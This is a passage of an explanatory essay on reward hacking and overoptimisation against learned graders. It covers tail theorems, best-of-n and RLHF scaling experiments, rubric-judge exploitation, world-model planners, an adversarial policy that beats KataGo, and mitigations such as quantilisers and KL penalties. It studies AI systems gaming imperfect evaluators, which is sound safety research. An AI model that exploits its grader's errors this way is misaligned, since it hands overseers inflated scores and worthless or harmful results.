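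Now suppose both densities have heavy tails, proportional to e<sup>−√x</sup> for positive x. The relative density is about e<sup>−14</sup> for the even split and e<sup>−10</sup> for the lopsided one. One component therefore most likely supplied nearly all of a score of 100. If large errors are more common than large values, that component is almost always the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives both theorems in full. They assume that value and error are independent and concern the average true value of plans that score at least t, as t grows without limit.

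- With heavy-tailed errors, this average falls back to the average of all plans, so the selection achieves nothing. The theorem requires true values to have a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors: the chance that a value exceeds t, multiplied by t<sup>p</sup> for some p above 1, must become negligible beside the chance that an error does. The errors must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does.
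- With errors whose tail falls off faster than any exponential, the average true value grows without limit, provided true values have a finite average and no upper bound.

Gui and colleagues study the case where true values are bounded, including errors that fall between those covered by the two theorems. As the search grows, the expected true value of the highest-rated plan approaches the best possible value if errors are normal, and the average if they are heavy-tailed. With Laplace errors, whose density falls off exponentially, it levels off in between. For example, if half of all plans are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the error density is proportional to e<sup>−|x|</sup>, then even an unlimited search picks a plan worth 1 only 73% of the time.

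The winner's true value can take many candidates to return to average. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t, a family of bell curves with heavy tails. By 512 candidates, the winner's true value had begun to fall for the heaviest tails they tried but was still rising for the lightest, although the theorem guarantees that it will eventually fall back. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) conclude in *Best-of-Tails* that a system should trust the top score when tails are light and be more pessimistic when they are heavy.

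Thomas and Kwa called the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic", and a reader objected that ending up no better off than before isn't a catastrophe. One of them replied that a randomly chosen plan is harmless only when the agent is weak, and that a random plan from a superintelligent agent might permanently leave the world in a random state.

### When errors depend on the plan's true value

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa's technical follow-up, gives a short proof that if error is independent of true value, a search does no worse on average than picking at random. A plan with error e reaches the threshold t only if its true value is at least t − e, and plans above a minimum value are on average no worse than plans in general. This holds for every e, so it holds overall.

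But independence is a very strong assumption, and Thomas and Kwa accept that real graders violate it. One reader pointed out that a smile on a human-looking face usually means a happy person, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. The same reader didn't expect a judge's errors to behave like random noise when a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, and Turner's argument is about errors like these.

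A grader can do serious damage simply by being more erratic about bad plans than about good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a system that draws n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. Right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ<sub>c</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, and wrong answers have mean μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>w</sub>. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a little searching helps and a lot of searching hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

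n = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)].

If right answers score 1 point higher on average, this is about 3,000 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and about seven when they differ by 0.5. All the errors here are normal, so the problem arises even with light tails.

Gui and colleagues prove a broader version for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on the plan's true value. As the search covers more plans, the true value of the highest-rated plan approaches the value at which the grader's errors vary most. If the errors vary most for terrible plans, the search ends up choosing terrible plans. In one simulation with this failure, the grader still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

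Better grading of excellent plans can even make matters worse. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal, and plans worth between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a variance of 4. The grader scores every other plan perfectly. If all plans had the noisier errors, a wider search would keep finding better plans without limit. With the improved grader, the top scores go to mediocre plans with lucky errors, and the winner's value never gets far. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but normal errors favour the upper end of the range, so it should be 1.)

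Picking the plan that an unbiased grader rates highest can also be worse than picking one at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a grader whose errors are equally likely to be upward or downward but grow very fast as plans get worse. It might score a plan worth −10 either a million too high or a million too low. These errors cancel on average, but the search picks the highest score, so it selects a bad plan whose error was upward.

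When errors depend on true value, heavy-tailed errors aren't always worse than light-tailed ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which the true value of top-scoring options falls as the score rises, and falls faster the lighter the error's tail.

These results allow many shapes for the curve of true value against breadth of search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the curve either goes in one direction or turns once. But with some graders it can turn twice. If a grader is misleading in the top 1% of its ranking but sound again in the top 0.01%, the winning plan's true value can rise, fall and rise again as the search broadens. Gui and colleagues prove only that the curve changes direction no more often than true value does as one moves up the grader's ranking.

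*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves another theorem, which does not rely on tails. It measures how many bits of information a stand-in goal carries about the true one, and shows that unless this number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the stand-in will cause a catastrophe. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, even a stand-in that carries few bits can improve on the present. This gives some support to schemes that restrain the search, such as KL penalties and quantilisation.

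### Searching with a map of the grader

An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans, and each further step it plans ahead multiplies that number by ten. If one plan in a million is a trap, there are 10<sup>14</sup> traps. If developers improve the grader until only one plan in a billion is a trap, the number falls to 10<sup>11</sup>, but planning three steps further ahead brings it back to 10<sup>14</sup>.

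A machine that checks a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to check 10<sup>20</sup> plans. For an agent that samples plans at random, the proportion of traps matters more than their number. If a trap requires 15 particular actions in the right order, one plan in 10<sup>15</sup> contains it, and a search of ten million plans has about one chance in a hundred million of finding it.

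But the agent may not have to search blindly. If the score rises a little with each correct action, the agent can find the actions one at a time, in at most 150 tries. If it understands the grader well enough to work out the trap, as evaluation-child does with his model of his mother, it needs only one try. The theorems about tails and best-of-N don't cover these cases, because they assume that candidates come from a fixed distribution and that the grader's scores don't affect which candidates are drawn. The chances in the table therefore don't apply to an agent that studies the grader and builds plans to exploit it.

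Kwa and colleagues tried a modest version of a directed search on Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how people would rate a text. There were more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible texts, and the scores of texts sampled from a chatbot looked light-tailed. They then used a technique from attacks on chatbots to adjust a text towards a higher score over 1,000 rounds. The chatbot would have written the best resulting text with a probability of about e<sup>−1340</sup>, so no feasible amount of sampling would have found it. That text scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's usual output, and far below the ten million in the parable. They could not rule out that a more powerful search would find much higher scores.

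## Experiments that search against a learned evaluator

Kwa and colleagues' search of one reward model shows how high its scores can go, but not how good the high-scoring texts are. To find that out, researchers need a second, better measure of quality that doesn't influence the search. Human ratings are the obvious candidate, but most researchers can't afford enough of them for a large experiment.

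### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they defined its scores as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer to each question as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, the graders, to predict these preferences. The graders had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a grader and scored the results with the gold model.

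The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-graded of n answers without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that its answers earn higher grades. With both methods, the grade kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Khalaf and colleagues call this peak the hacking threshold.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised answers from the original ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from the original model's average, closely followed these curves:

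best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the grader and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the grader's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 answers, for example, the whole gain would be lost at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

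Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their results look much more alike when plotted against the learned evaluator's grade, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Larger graders were more robust to optimisation. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly and the peak rose. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, graders of every size did little better than chance.

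The size of the actor mattered less than one might expect from Turner's argument. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between grade and gold score, so the more capable actor didn't exploit the grader more. But Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a grader. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

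Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the grader was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the grader may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising if those were the only errors.

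In best-of-n, the language model writes each answer without regard to the grader, and the program that picks the winner only compares scores. So a search can find a grader's errors without any agent aiming at a high score. This supports Turner's claims about graders and search, but leaves open whether any real system is a grader-optimiser. The reinforcement learning runs don't settle this either, because a model that had picked up a habit of padding its answers could produce the same curve as one that padded them to get a higher grade.

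### Better graders and fresh data

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods produce the same rise and fall. With GPT-4's judgments as the better measure, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods have no separate grader for the language model to optimise against, so overoptimisation is broader than the problem Turner criticised.

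Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how the peak depends on the amount of data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their graders had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

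The largest gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest grader, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth proportional to log M and 57.1% for growth proportional to M. The tests on the larger graders favoured the square root of log M over log M.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which true values are normally distributed:

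gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the divergence the search may use, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question at hand. Once K passes the second term in the brackets, searching harder can't raise the limit, however well the developers use their comparisons. More data raises it very slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every question, doubling the limit set by a thousand comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

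The proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing their quality. In practice, they can collect new comparisons of the answers the latest search found and retrain the grader on them. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds would add βd log k to the gold score.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, provided the actor restarted from the original model each time. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The improvement had begun to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

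This is modest evidence for the hope that developers can improve a grader alongside the actor, but it also matters when they start improving it. In one version, each round continued from the previous round's actor instead of restarting. The better grader did not undo the damage that an earlier one had done, and the average gold score never got above zero in the last two rounds.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments closer to current practice. The researchers trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. A second model judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three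 leading models from different companies.

With the weak grader, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the last check. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Bad credits also grew when they trained models at least two and four times as large, which fits Gao and colleagues' result on the size of the actor.

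The strong grader produced no such decline. The panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the grader's new medical credits throughout, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training stopped. So far, the better grader seems to have made extra optimisation harmless.

With the rubric, the panel of judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions, but when Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric away, the panel preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

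Gao and colleagues' design can't detect this kind of failure, because its gold score is correct by definition. The rubric-free judges may also have faults, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. Still, someone who had checked the strong grader only against a more careful reading of the same rubric would have concluded that there was no problem.

### Plans that fool the planner

Planners that search through a learned model of the world match Turner's argument more closely, because they score whole plans before acting. Their failures resemble the mosaic that an image classifier labelled a tabby cat. A classifier learns only to label pictures somewhat like real photographs, and an optimiser that can change every pixel soon produces pictures unlike them. A planner optimises actions instead of pixels, using the predicted distance from the goal as its score instead of the label.

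*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) draws this comparison for planners that follow the slope of the predicted cost. A small change in the state fed to a learned model can cause a large, spurious change in its prediction, so the paper's planner ignores slopes with respect to states and uses only those with respect to actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead trains the world model on trajectories disturbed to make its predictions as wrong as possible.

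Tian and colleagues' main planner searches by repeated rounds of sampling, without using gradients. They ran its current plan in a simulator after every round, so they could see when a good plan turned into a bad one. In Wall, a task with a door between two rooms, at least one round produced a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems. By the 30th round, the planner had replaced the working plan with one that failed in 64 of those 122 problems. Wherever they could compare the two plans, the world model rated the failed one higher.

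The table shows the percentage of problems that the plan solved on three tasks. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom is another task with a door.

| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the best round | 56 | 68 | 80 |
| 30 rounds | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| 60 rounds | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| 30 rounds with three times as many candidates | 45 | 59 | 76 |

Predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks, but the harm was severe only on Wall. On Cube and TwoRoom, the longer searches were mostly wasted effort.

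On Wall, the search gradually shifted from finding better plans to finding errors in the world model. In the 10th round, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By the 20th round, only 44% did, so more than half of the predicted difference came from the world model's errors.

The final predicted cost was about as low for plans that failed as for plans that worked, and on Wall it distinguished the two barely better than chance. Scores designed to detect unusual inputs did little better, because the planner had searched for plans whose predicted endings looked right, so even a bad plan's predicted ending looked like an ordinary scene from the training data.

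Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it on the other two tasks. On Cube, most bad plans already used ordinary actions, but in sequences that the model mispredicted. This is a small-scale version of Turner and Baker's worry that, in a large set of plans, the grader may overrate a combination of steps that each look harmless.

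The trouble on Wall came from a single error in the position labels. The agent moved two units for each unit of action in the training pictures, but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates and underestimated movement by half, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, the planner solved 82% of the problems and lost only 5% of those it had solved along the way.

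That is encouraging because one repair removed most of the damage. But the faulty model had passed its ordinary accuracy test, so developers would have had no reason to look for the mistake if they hadn't executed the plans. A failed plan does no harm in a simulator, but Turner's argument concerns plans that developers can't safely try out.

An agent that can act, look at the result and plan again is much less vulnerable. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds and allows replanning. With a second plan, it solved 88% of the problems. Even without replanning, the planner never lost a working plan during longer searches in two cases, a maze task with 50 solved problems and a block-pushing task with 46.

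One problem with using these results against grader-optimisers is that the error on Wall was in predicting what the actions would do, not in measuring success. An agent that wanted to get through the door, but searched the same faulty model equally hard, would choose the same bad plans. Turner's value-executing agent therefore needs some way to avoid searching like this, or to notice when its predictions are implausibly good.

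### Proteins, drugs and other designs

Chemists and biologists often search for designs that a learned predictor rates highly, and can then make and test the best ones. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* describes such a search against AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids and gives a confidence score for the prediction. The search altered sequences step by step until AlphaFold2 predicted the desired symmetrical shapes with high confidence. The researchers picked 150 high-scoring designs and tried to produce them in bacteria.

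Virtually none of the designs yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. A few were marginally soluble, but none of those passed both of the laboratory's structural checks. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold2 rated confidently although no real protein would have such properties. They kept the shapes and used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for them. AlphaFold2 then assessed only a few dozen sequences per shape instead of hundreds, which left less opportunity to exploit it. *AlphaDesign*, a later system that also searches against AlphaFold, still relies on a second network to rewrite the sequences.

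The laboratory results make this unusually good evidence that a high score can be worthless. AlphaFold2 may not have made an error, since it predicts shape and the proteins failed mostly on solubility. The researchers had used its confidence as a proxy for something it doesn't estimate. This hardly matters for Turner's argument, because people who try to build a grader for diamonds may also get one that measures something slightly different.

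Drug design shows a similar drift. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) searched for molecules that three predictors rated well as cancer drugs. The unrestricted search raised the predicted values, but its molecules looked less and less like the predictors' training data, and nothing like known drugs of this type. When the search rejected molecules too far from the training data, it found good candidates, including an approved drug. The researchers didn't make the unrestricted molecules, so nobody knows how bad they were. In *PairIT* (2026), removing a penalty for straying from the starting molecule led the system to settle on molecules that its predictor wrongly rated well, and its success rate fell to 0% on one task and 22% on another.

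Despite the optimizer's curse, a predictor can also underrate the best candidates that a search finds. In *Generative design of functional organic molecules for terahertz radiation detection*, six rounds of search produced molecules quite unlike the training data, and the predictor's average error grew a lot. But physical simulations showed that it had severely underestimated the best molecules.

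The success of a search also depends on how much the predictor has learned about the relevant designs. *Graph Diffusion Transformers are In-Context Molecular Designers* (2025) reports that extra queries to a predictor improved molecules on tasks with plenty of training data. On a task where the predictor had little data and couldn't represent the requirements, every search method scored zero.

Developers can't tell in advance from average accuracy which kind of predictor they have. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy, on the usual measure of fit, and still give its top rating to the worst candidate. They also tested 432 trained predictors on design problems where they knew the true value of every option, such as choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. In one condition, the rank correlation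 between accuracy and the loss from trusting the predictor's choice was only 0.33.

A more direct test worked much better. Ma and Zhao repeatedly drew a pool of candidates, selected the one the predictor scored highest, and checked its true value. With enough checks, the results had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the predictor's performance in a real search. Developers can therefore measure how well a grader performs under search, provided they can check the true value of the candidates it selects. The result applies only to the kind of candidates and breadth of search tested, and Ma and Zhao stress that it is no longer valid once the predictor or the candidates change.

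### A strong evaluator with an opponent

Unlike the searches above, research on the board game Go has involved an opponent that learned how to beat a strong evaluator. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, and it chooses moves by combining a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how the FAR.AI team and its collaborators trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version.

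The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be hard to attack. A Go program is designed to withstand an opponent trying to beat it, and looking further ahead should correct the network's mistakes. Extra search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when the program examined ten million positions per move. It also worked against two other strong Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), this gradually made the program immune to the original opponent, but a little more training let that opponent win again. The developers kept adding such positions until a few tenths of a percent of practice games started from them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained opponent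 still won 56% of its games against the network of May 2024, and that a human expert could reproduce the attacks.

This supports Turner's doubt that a grader would be secure against an equally intelligent actor, since the opponent needed far less training than the program it beat. It also shows that fixing the errors one attack reveals doesn't protect against the next. But the defence amounted to only a tiny share of KataGo's training, and it increased the computation the opponent needed for each percentage point of its win rate. The researchers who developed the original attack thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical.

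## Keeping the grader but limiting the search

KataGo's attackers needed a long training run to find its weaknesses. So even if designers can't remove every flaw from a grader, they may be able to stop a system from searching hard enough to find the worst ones. Several proposals keep the grader but restrict which plans it scores or how much its scores count.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

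In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser. It uses a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some trusted way of behaving, such as a person's. The quantiliser ranks plans by score and draws one from the top fraction q of the distribution (the top 1% if q = 0.01), in proportion to the plans' base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it gets closer to argmax.

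Let p(a) be the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantiliser divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other plan a probability of zero. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and is never negative, then

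Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a).

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, drawing a plan from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of drawing one from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or how the grader goes wrong.

In the earlier example, one plan in a million is a worthless trap that scores 100. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks a trap at most 0.000001/0.01, or 0.01%, of the time, and the ordinary plans in its top 1% are worth 1.9 on average. A stricter quantiliser that uses the top 0.01% gets ordinary plans worth 2.8 on average but picks a trap 1% of the time. If a trap were worth −1,000 instead of 0, traps would lower the average value of the first quantiliser's plans by 0.1 and the stricter one's by 10.

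A simple substitute is to draw 100 plans from the base distribution and take the best. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its chance is at most 100 times its base probability, the same limit. But the average worth is slightly lower, at 1.8. Taylor proved that no strategy with this limit on harm gets a higher average score than a quantiliser. Designers who know nothing else about the harm must allow for a single plan causing all of it, so they can't give any plan more than 1/q times its base probability. They get the highest average score by giving the top-rated plans that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1.

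The bound is only a multiple of the harm that the base distribution does, and Turner asked where this distribution would come from. If it makes every sequence of actions equally likely, almost every plan is useless, and Turner doubted that any threshold would leave mostly plans that make diamonds. A distribution learned from people is more sensible, but people rarely do the things that anyone would want a superintelligence to do. Designers could update it with whatever plans had worked well, but one reader pointed out that this brings back the original problem, because the supposedly trusted distribution would then be the product of a search for good results.

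Human behaviour might also be a worse base than it looks. If ordinary actions have enormous good and bad long-run effects that roughly cancel, a quantiliser might multiply the bad effects and lose the good ones. The derivation rules this out by assuming that the score can miss harms but not benefits. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee survives if there is a fixed limit on how much the score can underrate a plan. Without such a limit, quantilisers have no guarantee, and plain imitation is the safest strategy.

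Repeated choices weaken the bound too. An agent that makes two separate choices with q = 1/8 can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, whereas quantilising the pair as one choice allows only a factor of 8. For example, a program could buy or sell one share every minute, with buying and selling equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer could record the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, run the record as software. The trades could encode a dangerous AI even though no single trade became more than twice as likely.

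Carey tested quantilisers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned forwards. In another, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being further to the right. The third was a pinball game, where trapping the ball between two bumpers earned a high score in a way the designer didn't want. The quantilisers imitated the highest-scoring games in a set of recordings of human play. In all three games, they did better on the true measure than agents trained to maximise the score.

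The quantilisers did somewhat worse on the car and pinball games than imitating all of the recordings, though. The only one that clearly beat imitation was the strictest quantiliser in the hopping game, which used the top 1%. Pinball was the only game where the theory gave any guarantee. So these results are good evidence that less optimisation can be better than more, but weak evidence that quantilisation is the right amount.

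A quantiliser is hard to run for small q, because finding the top billionth of plans by sampling takes about a billion draws. In a newsletter comment, Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train one an open problem. One suggestion is to train the agent against a second system that bets on whether each plan came from the agent or from the base distribution. But this second system would be another learned judge, with flaws the agent could exploit.

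### Charging for unusual behaviour

Developers of chatbots commonly use a softer limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The model then maximises

average score − b × KL(P, p),

where p is the original distribution over outputs, P is the new one, and b sets the strength of the penalty.

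The best P has a simple form. Write s(a) for the score of a, and define new weights W(a) = p(a) × exp(s(a)/b) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the weights add up to 1. Substituting these into the objective turns it into

b × log Z − b × KL(P, W).

The model cannot change Z, and KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the maximum comes at P = W. The penalty therefore makes the model choose each output with a probability proportional to p(a) × exp(s(a)/b).

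The exponential is dangerous when some errors are huge. In the running example with b = 1, a trap's weight is multiplied by e<sup>100</sup>, so the agent almost certainly picks a trap. With b = 10, the factor is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, and the agent picks a trap about 2% of the time. But a penalty this strong also keeps the agent from improving much on ordinary plans.

| Method | Average worth of the ordinary plans it picks | Chance of picking a trap |
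|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 million | 3.7 | over 99.99% |
| Quantiliser, top 0.01% | 2.8 | 1% |
| Quantiliser, top 1% | 1.9 | 0.01% |
| KL penalty, b = 1 | 1.0 | almost 100% |
| KL penalty, b = 10 | 0.1 | 2% |
| KL penalty, b = 1, scores capped at 5 | 1.0 | 0.006% |

The quantilisers do better here because they use only a plan's rank, so a trap is no more likely to be chosen if it scores 100 instead of 10 at the same rank. Capping the scores gives the KL penalty some of the same protection. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded score prevents the worst outcome, but warn that a cap can cause new errors. For example, an agent that trades shares would stop distinguishing a large loss from a ruinous one.

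If errors are independent of true value, the penalty works much better. The weight exp(s/b) splits into one factor for the plan's value and another for its error, so the model favours valuable plans just as strongly as it would with a perfect grader. Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are also light-tailed and value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as b shrinks. The traps in the table violate the independence assumption because enormous errors occur only on worthless plans.

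For heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues prove that a model's average score can rise by any amount while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above x is e<sup>−√x</sup>. A chatbot could give an answer that scores over 100 million once in a million times, and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average score would rise by at least 100. The chance of such an answer was originally e<sup>−10,000</sup>, but because the chatbot gives one so rarely, the divergence is only about 0.01. Its answers are no better than before on average, but developers who watched only the score and the divergence would think training had gone very well.

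The theorem shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely keep increasing both the score and the divergence, which might allow real improvement. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence to a fixed limit. A model that already gets a huge score from rare answers could then raise its score further by making those answers more extreme and letting the rest get worse. Because a reward model's errors probably aren't independent of quality, they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

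*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, objects that KL divergence doesn't measure danger, since an unusual output can be harmless and an ordinary one disastrous. It also points out that developers can't easily judge how strong to make the penalty if they can't recognise the bad behaviour. Choosing q in a quantiliser is difficult for the same reason.

### Whether sampling is really a kind of search

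Readers of Turner and Baker's essay argued about whether an agent that samples plans from a learned distribution escapes the criticism of argmax. One reader compared human planning to an image generator guided by a classifier. A generative model supplies plausible plans, and a classifier steers the choice by estimating whether a plan would work. If the agent dropped the generative model and searched for the plan the classifier scored highest, this reader expected it to find nonsense, or at best something coherent but insane, such as a plan to make a plan to make a plan.

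Another reader replied that this kind of sampling is maximisation with a penalty for straying from the generative model. Under the KL penalty formula, the two match exactly when b = 1 and the score is log c(a), where c(a) is the classifier's probability that plan a succeeds. The formula then weights each plan by p(a) × c(a), as Bayes' rule would after learning that the chosen plan succeeds.

But the quantity being maximised is a property of a whole distribution, as the readers who had disagreed came to accept, so a sampled plan need not be the best-scoring one. One of these readers gave the example of having the language model GPT-3 write an essay, 600 word fragments long, in praise of a company. Sampling from the model should give a reasonable essay, whereas a search for the single best-scoring text could well return the word "good" 600 times. The KL penalty discourages always returning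 one text, because that would be a big departure from a model that could have written billions of different essays.

Sampling gives less protection when the goal is harder. Let C be the average of c(a) over the base distribution. No plan becomes more than 1/C times as likely, because c(a) can't exceed 1. If C is 1%, a trap with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a 0.01% chance of being sampled, as with the quantiliser. But suppose only one plan in a billion really achieves the goal, and the classifier gives the traps a score of 1. Traps are a thousand times as common as real successes, so the agent samples a trap 99.9% of the time. Another participant in the debate had similarly argued that the exciting uses of this method all involve asking for something extremely unlikely.

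Turner objected to describing ordinary thinking as argmax over a restricted set. Turner usually considers at most three plans, and most of the thinking consists of habits and quick judgements about what to think of next. Any procedure can be redescribed as a search by giving its output a score of 1 and everything else 0, so little follows from redescribing the classifier-guided agent as a grader-optimiser whose grader also checks that a plan looks normal. It is more useful to ask how much the method raises the probability of a bad plan. Sampling can raise it by a factor of up to 1/C.

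### Several graders, or a more cautious one

Designers could also make the score harder to exploit by averaging the scores of, for instance, three graders whose ordinary errors are independent. In the earlier example without traps, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is then worth 2.8 instead of 2.3. But averaging does little about traps. If one grader gives a trap 100 and the others give it 0, the trap still averages 33 and beats every plan that isn't a trap.

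Taking the lowest of the three scores removes traps that fool only one grader. If each grader has its own unrelated one-in-a-million traps, only one plan in 10<sup>18</sup> fools all three. But graders trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. Even models from different companies can share them. The same lopsided rubric misled all three judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. If one in a hundred of each grader's traps fools all three graders, a search of a billion plans will include about ten such traps. Penalising disagreement between the graders doesn't remove these traps, because the graders agree about them.

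Pessimistic scoring instead lowers a plan's score when the grader's training data contains little like it. Staying close to the training data helped in Yoshizawa and colleagues' drug search, but it had mixed results for Tian and colleagues' planner, which could still combine familiar actions into bad plans.

Too much pessimism can make an agent reject the best plans, because they may be unfamiliar too. Hsu and colleagues sensibly advise more pessimism when tails are heavy, but an ordinary sample of plans may show very little about a tail that only a wide search would reach.

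### Approving one step at a time

Designers can also limit what the grader has to judge at once. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action an overseer would rate highest. The overseer rates how promising the next action seems, so the agent doesn't have to search through long plans for one with a high predicted payoff.

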